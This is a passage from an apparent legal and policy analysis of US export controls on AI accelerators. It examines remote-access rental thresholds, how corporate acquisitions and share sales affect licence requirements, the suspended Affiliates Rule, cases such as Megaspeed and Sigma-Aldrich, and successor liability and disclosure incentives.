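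The share also depends on what counts as the data center. If the company's servers are in a building with 4,000 comparable accelerators belonging to several operators, the Chinese customer uses less than a fifth of the building's computing but nearly all of the company's. BIS's phrase, as the law firms quote it, does not specify which total to use.

In a data center with fewer than about 1,500 H100s, a single restricted customer meets the majority test, by passing half of the computing power, before it reaches the 12,000,000 TPP threshold; in a larger one, it reaches the TPP threshold first. A customer with six of the ten H100s in a small laboratory could meet the majority test, although six are too few to train a leading model.

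A customer could still assemble a lot of computing by renting from several operators. Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators that have 2,000 each. It uses 37.5 per cent of each data center and stays below 12,000,000 TPP at every site, but has 7,500 accelerators and 118.7 million TPP in total. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to use them all for one training run, though the company could run separate experiments or serve a finished model. If the company connected the sites itself, BIS might consider them linked, but the operators might never learn about each other.

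### Rentals that BIS does not hear about

Section 744.24 does not cover data centers in the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent all the computing in an Ohio data center without triggering §744.24, even though renting 800 H100s in Osaka would require a licence. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centers that US companies run. Excluding data centers in the United States makes some sense because US authorities can investigate a domestic operator directly, but they would need to know which operators to investigate.

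The requirement also does not cover customers without a link to a restricted country. If a German or Brazilian company rents all 800 accelerators for its own use, the Japanese company needs no licence and files no report, whatever model the customer trains. This fits BIS's aim of keeping computing from particular countries, but an authority that wants to know who could train a dangerous model has little reason to exempt customers because of their nationality.

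BIS learns about rentals mainly from licence applications and from reports under the recommender exception. The monthly §743.10 reports concern hardware and do not apply in Japan. An operator that decides, rightly or wrongly, that it needs no licence normally sends BIS nothing about its customers. BIS could therefore have complete records on a Chinese retailer that uses 800 accelerators to rank its products, but none on a Chinese AI developer that rents 400.

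A register of large rentals would require operators to report the start and end of every contract above a certain capacity, including those that need no licence. For hourly customers, operators could report only peak and total use each month, which would show who had used substantial computing without listing every job. The customer screening that BIS already expects would supply some of this information, but the rule does not require anyone to compile it.

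### Legal authority and the Remote Access Security Act

Some lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to do all this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 statute to remote access through cloud services, so critics can reasonably ask why it sought a power that it now claims to have. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, but it was still not law when BIS issued the rule in November.

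BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Its best argument is that §744.24 regulates chips, and that the rental is only the reason for requiring a licence. Export controls have often restricted ordinary goods because of what the recipient would do with them, and a supplier that ships servers to a data hall serving Chinese customers is exporting those servers. Supporting a bill that would make a power explicit also does not concede that the power is absent.

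That argument is convincing for new shipments but much less so for chips already installed. When the Japanese company replaces one remote customer with another, the only new transaction is a contract for services, so BIS must rely on the words "end use" to treat it as a transfer of hardware. Jones Day describes the result as requiring licences "based on services provided through the use of items". The 2018 statute exempts BIS's work from most ordinary judicial review, so a court may not consider the question until a company contests a penalty.

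The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt in future, but it would not by itself create a register. If Congress does not enact the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will have to start again.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would lapse on the same day if not enacted. It deals mainly with shipments and would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going to China and other adversaries, much as it reviews large arms sales. It could affect remote access through a proposed exemption that would let trusted American companies send chips to data centers abroad without individual licences if they met security standards. The Commerce Department could use those standards to limit whom the companies rent to, but a Japanese operator that buys its own chips would be largely unaffected.

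### The retroactive reading

BIS's interpretation of §744.23 is harder to defend because BIS applies it retroactively. The agency says the control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases in which a restricted company receives the chips or is their end user in the usual sense. It advises companies that violated the control under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. An operator that rented most of its data hall to a Chinese group in 2024 may therefore learn in 2026 that the chips had needed a licence.

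BIS has a case based on its 2023 wording, "for an entity", because "for" is naturally broader than "to". If a Chinese company pays a Singaporean firm to buy servers and run them solely for the Chinese company's benefit, it would be strange to say the servers are not for that company. BIS can also argue that a narrower reading would have defeated the control from the start.

But the 50 per cent figure does not appear in the text of §744.23 that Holland & Knight quote, and BIS had told companies in opinions of 2009 and 2014 that computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the claim that the prohibition had existed since 2023. The objection seems strongest for ordinary cloud operators whose largest customer happened to be Chinese, and weakest for halls built and equipped for one Chinese customer.

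Under the 90-day provision, such an operator has to describe its current customers if it applies for a licence to continue, and the description may show that, on BIS's reading, it has already violated §744.23. If it doesn't apply, it risks losing access to new chips.

### Checking the customers' customers

The third complaint is about cost, because a data center may have to ask what its customers do for others. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information, so operators may have to renegotiate them, and customers may then have to change their own contracts. A customer that trains models for a competitor of the operator's parent company would have good commercial reasons not to share this information.

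BIS responds that a rule limited to direct customers would be easy to evade. A Chinese developer could have a new company in Singapore rent the 800 accelerators and train the developer's model, and the Japanese company would truthfully report a Singaporean customer. The presumption of knowledge has a similar purpose, because without it a supplier would do best not to ask its customers any questions.

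Both points are sound, but they support checks of different depth. It is reasonable to ask a customer that rents 800 accelerators who owns it and whether it trains models for others, because such customers are few and each pays a lot. Tracing every company that subscribes to a model running on those accelerators takes much more work, and each subscriber may use a tiny part of the accelerators' capacity. BIS could reduce the burden by exempting operators from investigating indirect customers that use less than a set share of computing. Companies can propose such a limit in their comments on the rule.

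## Sale of the company that owns the chips

The Japanese company's shareholders can sell the company instead of its servers. Initially, the 800 accelerators stay in the same racks, and the same staff run them for the same customers. But the new owner can appoint the directors, and so can soon decide who the customers will be. Whether this counts as a transfer depends partly on how the lawyers structure the deal.

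### Four ways to buy the business

In an asset sale, the buyer purchases the servers and whatever else it wants, such as the lease of the hall and the customer contracts. Title passes to the buyer, and the selling company continues to exist, holding cash instead of the chips. In a share sale, the buyer purchases the company's shares from its shareholders. The company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, so it keeps title to the servers when the shares are sold.

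In a forward merger, the target merges into the buyer and ceases to exist, and the law passes all its property to the buyer without a bill of sale for each server. In a reverse triangular merger, the buyer sets up an empty subsidiary, which merges into the target and disappears. The target becomes the buyer's subsidiary and keeps title to everything it owned, and its former shareholders receive cash or shares in the buyer. The result is the same as buying every share, but a majority vote can usually bind shareholders who would have refused to sell. Japanese law has no exact equivalent, though a share exchange can also turn the target into a wholly owned subsidiary.

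| Deal | Who owns the 800 accelerators afterwards? | Does title move? | Does the end user change under the EAR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset sale | The buyer | Yes | Yes, if the buyer runs the servers |
| Share sale | The Japanese company | No | Not on the plain wording |
| Forward merger | The buyer, which has absorbed the company | Yes, automatically | Probably |
| Reverse triangular merger | The Japanese company | No | Not on the plain wording |

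On a strict reading, a forward merger can count as a transfer (in-country) even when it raises no export control concern. If a Tokyo group merges two of its own subsidiaries to save on accounting, a different legal person now runs the servers, so there has been a transfer. Yet selling all the shares of the company that owns the chips to a group in Beijing might not be one. A lawyer could argue that the surviving subsidiary continues the absorbed one, so the end user is the same, but that argument would also work for a merger into a Chinese group's Osaka subsidiary.

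### Meso Scale and SQL Solutions

American courts have considered whether a reverse triangular merger transfers anything, mostly in disputes over contracts that forbid assignment, the transfer of contractual rights to someone else. The best-known decision is *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche*, from the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2013. Roche had bought BioVeris, a diagnostics company, through such a merger in 2007. BioVeris held rights in a technology that Meso Scale also used, and an agreement barred the parties from assigning their rights "by operation of law or otherwise" without consent. Roche later dismissed BioVeris's staff and closed its business. Meso Scale argued that BioVeris was now a shell and that its rights had in substance gone to Roche.

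The court ruled for Roche because BioVeris had survived the merger with the same rights as before, and so had assigned nothing. Vice Chancellor Donald Parsons compared the merger to a purchase of shares, which Delaware courts do not ordinarily treat as an assignment by the company. He also noted that Meso Scale could have negotiated a change-of-control clause.

A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991). Sybase, a competitor of Oracle, had used a reverse triangular merger to acquire a company that held a licence for Oracle's software. The court held that the merger had transferred the licence, which required Oracle's consent. It relied on California decisions under which a change in the legal form of a business's ownership can transfer its rights, and on the federal policy of letting copyright owners choose who uses their work. Parsons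 declined to follow this decision.

Neither case concerns export controls or binds BIS. *Meso Scale* seems the better guide to a definition that depends on which legal person uses an item. *SQL Solutions* is closer to the purpose of export controls, because Oracle, like BIS, cared about who would ultimately benefit. The word "transfer" may not cover a reverse triangular merger, even with "by operation of law" added, so a transfer report should mention changes of control separately.

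### The ultimate parent on the day of shipment

A US exporter must check where the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters at the time of the export, reexport or transfer. According to *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, BIS issued its May guidance, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after an anonymous paper about chips going to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries circulated in Washington. One unnamed industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been shipped this way over the previous year. An Nvidia official said the company could not have made such shipments because the Commerce Department had already imposed a licence requirement on it by letter.

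The test applies at each transaction, so the date of a share sale matters. Suppose the Japanese company receives 20 servers in March, a Beijing group buys all its shares in April, and another 20 servers are due in May. The May delivery needs a licence because of the new parent, but the purchase does not create a licence requirement for the March delivery.

Replacement parts are also new shipments. If 5 per cent of the 800 modules fail each year and BIS refuses licences for replacements, the company will have about 760 working accelerators after one year and 720 after two, which is below the 758 H100s needed to exceed 12 million TPP. Refusing licences would limit what the Beijing group could gain from the purchase, but only slowly, and the group could use a large cluster in the meantime.

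In Malaysia, the timing creates a gap in BIS's records. When an American group's Malaysian subsidiary receives 100 servers without a licence, the monthly §743.10 report names the American parent. If the subsidiary later sells the servers to a Singaporean investor that will run them, it needs a licence unless an exception applies. But if the American group sells the investor all the subsidiary's shares, the subsidiary keeps the servers and has apparently made no transfer. BIS's records would still show an American ultimate parent, and no rule discussed so far requires anyone to correct them.

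It can also be unclear who the ultimate parent is. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that companies have asked since 2023 whether an entity can have several ultimate parents. The May guidance didn't settle the question, and it arguably prolonged the debate by referring at one point to entities with "ultimate parent companies" in restricted countries. Individual owners raise a similar problem. If a wealthy resident of Shanghai personally bought every share in the Japanese company, the top company in the chain would arguably still be the Japanese one, headquartered in Osaka.

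### If a Beijing group buys the shares

The harder question is whether buying the Japanese company's shares changes the end user of the 800 accelerators it already has. If it does, the purchase is a transfer (in-country) to a restricted-country company and needs a licence. Otherwise, the Beijing group can acquire a company with 800 H100s that BIS might have refused to let the group import.

The argument that the end user has not changed relies mainly on the EAR's definition of an end user as the person who receives and uses the item. The Japanese company received the H100s and still uses them, while the Beijing group has received only shares. BIS has also usually treated a subsidiary as separate from its parent. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that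 restrictions on a listed company did not previously extend to a legally distinct subsidiary unless the subsidiary was acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell".

BIS can write rules about ownership, as it did for spacecraft, and it sometimes reads its definitions literally. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), BIS said that "worldwide" controls do not cover exports to the United States, because its definitions of export and reexport do not include shipments into the country. By the same reasoning, a definition that does not mention ownership should not cover a purchase of shares.

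The opposing argument starts from the purpose of the control. Since 2023, BIS has required licences based on the location of the recipient's ultimate parent, so that location helps determine whether an end user is acceptable. On that view, a company becomes a different end user when a parent in Beijing replaces its parent in Tokyo, even if its name and registration number stay the same. BIS took a similar approach in its November rule, which treated a switch to restricted customers as a change of end use even though the machines still do the same kind of work. A narrow reading would also let a Chinese group avoid the licence requirement by buying a company that already owns the chips.

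The textual argument seems stronger, because the purpose of a control cannot easily add an event that the definition leaves out. But no BIS guidance or court decision appears to settle the question. The May guidance deals with exports to companies that already have a restricted-country parent. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated in June, clarifies that the guidance also covers the related ".z" items, which doesn't help here. Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale discuss changes in how installed chips are used, but a company can change owners without changing how it uses its chips.

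The Beijing group's position would be weaker if the sale was already planned when the chips arrived. If the Japanese company ordered the servers while negotiating its own sale, BIS could argue that the original shipment was "for" the Chinese buyer.

The other case is when the group starts using the chips. If its engineers in Beijing train a model on all 800 accelerators, the data center passes the §744.24 threshold, and the Japanese company needs a licence regardless of the status of the share sale.

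The Japanese company might also have been using all 800 accelerators to train its own models before the sale and continued to do so afterward. Its parent is now in Beijing, so it is itself a restricted-country company. On a literal reading, the share sale alone would have turned a permitted end use into a prohibited one. BIS would still have to show that a data center can "provide access" to its own operator, a phrase that does not naturally describe a company using its own machines.

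BIS could make such a purchase less attractive without winning these arguments. WilmerHale notes that the November rule lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to certain persons. A letter to Nvidia and the main server makers could cut off the Japanese company's supply of new chips soon after the sale. But BIS would have to know about the sale, and the letter would not affect the 800 accelerators already in the racks.

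### The Affiliates Rule

BIS has suspended its broader ownership rule, the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025 according to the Federal Register (2025). The rule extends certain restrictions to foreign companies in which parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or parts of the Treasury's sanctions list together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. Under the rule, an exporter that knows of a listed owner but cannot establish the size of its stake must get a licence or find an applicable exception.

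BIS adds together the stakes held by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies with 30 and 20 per cent, which jointly reach the limit. The rule also applies through chains of companies. If a listed company owns half of a holding company in Singapore, which owns half of the Japanese company, the rule covers the holding company. It then covers the Japanese company too, because the holding company owns 50 per cent of it, although the listed company's economic share is only 25 per cent.

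Control without sufficient ownership does not meet the test. A company would fall outside the rule even if a listed party held 49 per cent of its shares and could appoint every director, as long as no other listed party owned a stake. However, BIS treats such ties as a warning sign. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that a significant minority stake or overlapping boards should lead an exporter to investigate further.

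The Affiliates Rule would add less for AI chips than for exports generally, because a company with a Chinese ultimate parent already needs a licence to receive them, whether or not the parent is on a list. The rule would mainly add companies that have several listed shareholders but no obvious parent in a restricted country, and would extend licence requirements to other equipment they need. Like the ultimate-parent test, it applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item, so even if it were in force, it would not clearly cover chips that a company already had when a listed party bought its shares.

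A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, and BIS later extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) says that BIS left the rule unchanged and that it will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the extension to the US–China trade truce, under which Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. Whether the rule returns may therefore depend more on trade talks than on its merits.

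Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do during the suspension. Crowell & Moring says that exporters must still resolve uncertain ownership, a duty known as Red Flag 29. But Foley Hoag places Red Flag 29 in a supplement to Part 732 of the EAR, and the 2025 notice suspended the rule's amendments to that part, so Crowell & Moring's view is hard to reconcile with the notice. An exporter that knows of a listed shareholder would still be wise to ask questions, because the ordinary rules on diversion apply.

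### Ownership checks on data center customers

The Remote Access Rule, which is in force, deals with ownership differently, by requiring suppliers to ask data centers how they screen customers. In the rule's preamble, quoted by National Law Review, BIS says the checks on customers' owners are meant to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

Suppose a Beijing group moves its AI team into a new Singaporean company, keeps 40 per cent of the shares and sells the rest to several outside investors. The new company then rents all 800 accelerators from the Japanese company. Its ultimate parent may no longer be in Beijing, but a proper check would reveal the group's 40 per cent stake.

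The Japanese company may not need a licence despite the stake, because most of the law firms say the requirement depends on headquarters. Jones Day describes it more broadly, as covering customers "owned or controlled by" people or companies in restricted countries. On the narrower reading, the operator would still have to check whether the Singaporean company trains models for the Beijing group, since that computing would count towards the threshold.

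A customer can also be sold during its contract. If a German developer rents all 800 accelerators and a Beijing group then buys the developer, the Japanese company is providing more than 12 million TPP to a company whose parent is in a restricted country. On the plain wording, the Japanese company's data center has moved to a prohibited end use, even though the company has signed no new contract and may not know about the purchase. So selling a customer can create a licence requirement more clearly than selling the company that owns the chips. Operators could protect themselves by requiring large customers to report a change of parent before it takes effect and by reserving the right to suspend service.

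The checks on customers do not show BIS who owns the data center company itself. The ultimate-parent test requires a supplier to establish this for each new shipment, but an operator that orders nothing for two years might not be asked about its owners in that time. National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether they can detect changes in a data center's end use after delivery. A supplier could ask about new owners at the same time with little extra work.

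### Export licences when a business is sold

A buyer may also want the target's licences to export items from the United States, but under §750.10 of the EAR the target may not transfer them without BIS's written approval. The new holder must be subject to US jurisdiction, have a principal interest in the transaction and accept responsibility for the shipments. The parties must give reasons for the transfer, identify the licences and state whether anyone is paying for them. BIS allows only one transfer of each licence.

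Suppose a server maker in Texas has a licence to send 100 servers to Johor and sells the assets of its server business to a company in Ohio. The Ohio company is a different legal person, so it must ask BIS to transfer the licence or apply for a new one. If it buys the Texas company's shares instead, the Texas company still holds the licence and §750.10 does not apply. BIS therefore learns of some sales of exporters through §750.10, but not of share sales. The section also doesn't cover reexport licences, so a buyer of the Japanese company's assets could not use it to take over a licence to send servers from Osaka to Singapore.

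Squire Patton Boggs warns that having to replace a target's licences can significantly disrupt the business. This gives buyers a reason to prefer a share sale or a reverse triangular merger, which BIS is also less likely to hear about.

A licence covers only the transaction described in the application, so a planned shipment can become unlawful even if the exporter keeps its licence. If BIS licensed a Texas exporter to ship 100 servers to a Malaysian company with a Japanese parent, and a Beijing group bought that company before delivery, the exporter should not assume that the licence still applies.

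### Megaspeed

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed shows why a company's origin and its present ownership need separate entries. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023 and since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. At the assumed price of $300,000 for an eight-accelerator server, that sum would buy about 53,000 accelerators, though the purchases may have included other equipment.

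The newspaper reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Police in Singapore were also investigating the company. Nvidia said at the time that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. The case was still prominent in November 2026, when the National Law Review article on the 50 per cent rule described the claims of diversion as allegations. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that Senator Pete Ricketts cited Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed to support another export control bill.

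Shipments of Nvidia's chips to Megaspeed after mid-November 2023 generally needed a licence if 7Road or another Chinese company was still Megaspeed's ultimate parent when the chips arrived. If the split had ended that relationship, Megaspeed's Chinese origin alone did not create the requirement. Investigators would therefore need to know who owned Megaspeed on each delivery date, not just who owns it now.

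They would also have to distinguish who owned the chips from who used them, because it was apparently legal at the time to rent computing to Chinese customers (BIS now disputes this in some cases) but illegal to send the chips to China without a licence. Megaspeed's corporate history might justify an inspection, but only an inspection or reliable location data could show whether the chips had left.

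### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's acquisition of xAI in February 2026 put a much larger group of chips under a new ultimate parent company. xAI had said that Colossus, its first data center in Memphis, contained about 200,000 GPUs. If each had the TPP of an H100, the total would be about 3.2 billion, more than 260 times the Remote Access Rule's threshold.

The acquisition seems to have left xAI's leases in place, since two of the three Valor leases in SpaceX's filing predate it. If xAI and its subsidiaries remained separate legal entities, they also kept title to the chips they owned. A register of legal owners would have shown no change, and a location check would have shown the chips still in Memphis.

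US export controls did not require anyone to tell BIS about the deal, because the chips were inside the United States. Even if the data center had been in Osaka, the ultimate-parent test would have given the same result before and after the deal, because both xAI and SpaceX had their headquarters in the United States.

How much control changed is debatable. Elon Musk led both SpaceX and xAI, so the chips stayed under his control. But SpaceX could now raise money for the chips, guarantee their leases and set xAI's priorities as part of a larger group. A register meant to show who could train a large model should have recorded SpaceX as the new parent and noted that Musk controlled both companies. Without that note, an official might have mistaken a reorganization of Musk's businesses for the arrival of a new competitor.

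### Spinoffs, joint ventures and insolvency

A spinoff can combine a transfer of title with a change of parent. Suppose the Japanese company moves 400 accelerators to a new subsidiary and then gives the subsidiary's shares to its shareholders. The first step changes the legal person that runs the chips, so it is probably a transfer (in-country). The second keeps the chips with the subsidiary but removes its parent, leaving two independent companies with about 6.3 million TPP each, although the same people own both. A register that added up computing by ultimate parent would list half the total under each company, even if they kept running their servers as one system.

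Minority stakes are harder to judge by percentage. A Chinese investor with 30 per cent of the Japanese company might only collect dividends, or it might have a contractual right to veto any large customer. The ultimate-parent test would usually produce the same result in both cases, but an authority concerned with control should give the veto more weight than the size of the stake.

A joint venture owned equally by a Japanese group and a Chinese group may have two ultimate parents or none. BIS has not said whether a company can have more than one, so a careful exporter would seek a licence before supplying the venture. If the Chinese group were on the Entity List, its 50 per cent stake would extend the list's restrictions to the venture under the Affiliates Rule once the rule's suspension ended.

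In an insolvency, a trustee may sell the servers to the highest bidder in an asset sale. A court order that frees the servers from lenders' claims does not remove an export licence requirement. The creditors may instead take over the company by exchanging the debt they hold for new shares. The company then keeps all 800 accelerators, but its ultimate parent may be a fund that bought the debt cheaply a few months earlier. A trustee trying to pay creditors quickly has little time to investigate bidders, so requiring each bidder to prove who owns it would help.

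## Successor liability: who answers for export violations after an acquisition

Under the doctrine of successor liability, the buyer of a business can be held liable for violations committed before the purchase. If the Japanese company once shipped servers without a licence it needed, the new owner of its 800 accelerators may also have to pay the penalty. A buyer that knows this may examine the export records before signing, and may tell BIS what it finds. BIS, which might otherwise never learn of the sale, could then get some of the information in a transfer report without requiring one.

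### Buying shares and buying assets

After a share sale, the company that committed the violation still exists, so BIS can charge it as before without relying on successor liability. The new parent is not usually liable itself, but any penalty reduces the value of the company it now owns. For instance, Boeing bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000 and renamed it Boeing Satellite Systems. In 2003 that company and its former parent, Hughes Electronics, agreed to a $32 million settlement with the State Department, which controls military exports. The charges concerned help given to China after failed rocket launches in the 1990s, years before Boeing owned the business.

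For an asset sale, the general rule is that the buyer does not take on the seller's liabilities. American courts recognise four traditional exceptions:

- the buyer expressly or impliedly agrees to assume the liabilities;
- the deal amounts to a merger in all but name;
- the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller;
- the parties arranged the sale fraudulently to escape liability.

Courts often apply the second and third exceptions only if the seller's shareholders end up with a stake in the buyer. If the Japanese company exchanged its servers for shares in the buyer and then dissolved, its shareholders would still own part of the same business. If it sold the servers for cash, its shareholders would get no stake in the buyer, and neither exception would normally apply.

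Some courts, mainly in labour and environmental cases, dropped the shareholder requirement and asked whether the business had carried on much as before. Under this "substantial continuity" test, a court considers whether the buyer keeps the same staff, premises, name, assets and general operations, sells the same products, and presents itself as the old business. A buyer that moves the 100 servers to its own hall in Nagoya, under its own name and staff, would meet few of these criteria. It would meet nearly all of them by taking over the Osaka hall, engineers, customers and name, even if it paid cash.

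### The Sigma-Aldrich ruling

The leading export case concerns Research Biochemicals Limited Partnership, which sold biochemicals including tetrodotoxin, the poison found in pufferfish. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, alleged 264 unlicensed exports to countries such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan between March 1996 and early April 1997. It addressed its charging letter to Sigma-Aldrich, a Missouri company that had acquired the business only on 9 April 1997. It also charged two other companies in the Sigma-Aldrich group.

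Sigma-Aldrich Corporation and a holding company in its group bought all the units in the partnership for about $18 million, with the holding company taking about 99 per cent of them. On the same day, the partnership transferred its assets to a third group company, Sigma-Aldrich Research Biochemicals, which agreed to perform the partnership's contracts and assume its liabilities. Sigma-Aldrich Research Biochemicals continued exporting the toxins without interruption.

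The three companies asked an administrative law judge, Peter Fitzpatrick, to dismiss the charges for exports made before the purchase. They argued that the export rules did not provide for successor liability, and that it was unfair to punish innocent purchasers when BIS could pursue the partnership. They also argued that two of them had bought only partnership interests, not assets.

Fitzpatrick rejected the motions in August 2002. He reasoned that export law penalises any "person" who breaks the rules, that the word includes companies, and that a general federal statute on interpretation treats references to a company as including its successors. The regulations also let BIS extend an order denying export privileges from the offender to related persons. He thought enforcement would be unnecessarily hampered without successor liability. The partnership was not a viable substitute defendant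 because it had been dissolved for not paying its taxes and had no significant assets.

Fitzpatrick considered substantial continuity an appropriate test for export cases and found that the company that took the assets showed "all of the hallmark signs" of it. The liability of the other two companies was less clear. Holders of partnership units are not ordinarily liable for the partnership's violations unless they controlled its operations. But there was no evidence that the company that took the assets had paid anything for them, so either the partnership had given its business away or the two parents had acquired it first and passed it on. Fitzpatrick left that question for a hearing.

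On 4 November 2002, the day the hearing was due to begin, BIS announced a settlement in *Sigma-Aldrich Pays $1.76 Million Penalty to Settle Charges of Illegal Exports* (2002). It covered 318 charges: 80 unlicensed exports before the purchase, 188 after it, 25 false statements on export declarations and 25 failures to keep records. The maximum penalty, at $11,000 per violation, was about $3.5 million. BIS reduced it because the available evidence indicated that none of the toxins were meant for weapons. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

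The Sigma-Aldrich case is a weaker precedent than BIS officials suggested when they said it showed that buyers should scrutinise a target's export practices. The buyer itself had made most of the exports covered by the settlement. The company that took the assets had also agreed to assume the partnership's liabilities, so it might have been liable under the first traditional exception alone. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that Sigma-Aldrich never challenged the ruling in the US courts. In *New York v. National Service Industries* (2003), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, abandoned the substantial continuity test for environmental cases. Fitzpatrick had relied on an earlier decision from that court, among others.

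The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 strengthened the statutory argument for successor liability by including successors in its definition of a person, but it does not say who counts as a successor. A buyer that pays cash for the 100 servers, refuses the seller's liabilities and moves the machines elsewhere would still have a good defence. However, the Association of Corporate Counsel's *A Lean Approach to Evaluating and Addressing Export Compliance Issues* warns that even asset purchases carry a risk of liability, which includes losing export privileges as well as paying a penalty.

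### The Justice Department's policy and White Deer

BIS imposes civil penalties, while the Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations. Under a March 2024 policy from its National Security Division, the department generally does not prosecute a buyer that discloses the target's crimes within 180 days of closing, cooperates, and corrects the problems within a year of closing. Prosecutors may extend both deadlines if reasonable. The policy covers only the buyer, so the acquired company may still face charges, and BIS may still seek a civil penalty.

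The first company to benefit publicly was White Deer, a private equity firm. In 2020 it bought Unicat, a Texas company that sells catalysts to refineries. The next year it discovered that Unicat had made sales that violated US sanctions and export controls, and it reported them about a month later. The Justice Department gave White Deer credit for disclosing the violations quickly and for helping to convict Unicat's former chief executive. Unicat received a non-prosecution agreement and forfeited about $3.3 million. It also settled with BIS, and with the Treasury's sanctions office over sanctions on Iran and Venezuela.

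Cleary Trade Watch's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First Declination Under Merger-Related Safe Harbor Provisions* (2025) presents the June 2025 decision not to prosecute White Deer as evidence of the safe harbor policy's benefits. The decision does show that prosecutors will apply the policy generously, since White Deer made its disclosure about ten months after the purchase. But the policy did not exist when White Deer came forward in 2021, so the promise of leniency cannot have persuaded it to do so.

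### What disclosure is worth at BIS

The incentives BIS itself offers are mostly financial. Suppose the Japanese company shipped 20 of its servers from Singapore to Osaka in 2024, while a Beijing group owned it, without the licence that its Chinese ownership required. A Texas cloud company later buys all its shares and finds the shipping papers. At the assumed price of $300,000 a server, the shipment was worth $6 million. If BIS treated the shipment as one violation, its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* would set the following starting point for a penalty.

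| | Company discloses | Company does not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $3 million | Up to $6 million |
| Egregious case | Up to $6 million | Up to $12 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for the circumstances. If the violation had involved a lease, BIS would generally use the value of the lease instead of the price of the servers, so the same hardware could lead to a much smaller penalty.

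If penalties always reached these ceilings, disclosing an ordinary case would save money only if the chance of being caught was more than 50 per cent. If staying silent also made BIS treat the case as egregious, the company would be risking $12 million to avoid paying $3 million, and disclosure would save money if the chance of being caught was more than 25 per cent. In practice, BIS may close a disclosed case with a warning letter or no action, which makes disclosure more attractive. BIS also treats deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as an aggravating factor. But it defines this as a firm's silence about a violation the firm itself committed, so a buyer of assets could argue that this does not cover the seller's violations.

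BIS's specific concession to buyers is narrower than the Justice Department's. If a buyer takes reasonable steps to uncover, correct and disclose an acquired business's earlier violations, BIS typically won't count them as part of the buyer's record when it settles other violations by the buyer. It does not promise to waive the penalty for the earlier violations themselves.

Under *Part 764*, BIS gives credit for a disclosure only if it arrives before a US agency has learned substantially the same facts from another source and begun an inquiry. The company should send a first notice as soon as possible and a full account within 180 days of that notice. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of transactions, which for the Texas company would mean reconstructing how most of the H100s reached Osaka.

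### Unlawfully exported chips in the racks

The Texas company has a more immediate problem than the penalty, because 160 accelerators tied to an export violation are running in its new subsidiary's data hall. General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, restricts what a company may do with such chips once it knows of the violation, and no licence exception applies. Part 764 repeats the restriction and makes clear that it also covers people outside the United States.

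The Texas company could run the 20 servers without breaching this rule until it saw the papers. Once it knows their history, it may not use them, sell them or even keep them switched off in storage, even though the Beijing group has gone and the same shipment might need no licence today. The prohibition attaches to the hardware, so it would also apply to a buyer who took only the servers and knew their history, even if that buyer was not the seller's successor under any of the tests.

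A company that discloses a violation to BIS can ask at the same time for permission to keep using the items, and anyone else who learns of a violation can notify BIS and make the same request. The request must give the nature of the violation, the quantity, value and ECCN of the items, the parties' names and addresses, and the intended end use. A transfer report contains nearly the same information. Permission covers future use but does not excuse the original violation, and the rule sets no deadline for BIS to answer. Sending the servers back to the United States requires only a notice.

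This gives an honest buyer a stronger reason to come forward than a reduced penalty does, because the 20 servers lose value every month they stand idle. For AI chips, however, BIS has weakened that incentive for now with the reprieve for "bona fide" operators in its May 2026 guidance. If the Texas company's subsidiary qualifies, it can keep the servers running without asking BIS.

The prohibition can also discourage investigation, because a buyer that opens the shipping files may learn of a violation it might otherwise have missed and have to shut down a fifth of its servers. Ignoring obvious warnings isn't safe, since they may amount to knowledge under the EAR. But if there are no warnings, a superficial check is cheaper than a thorough one and leaves the buyer freer to keep using the servers.

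### Whether fear of penalties can replace transfer reports

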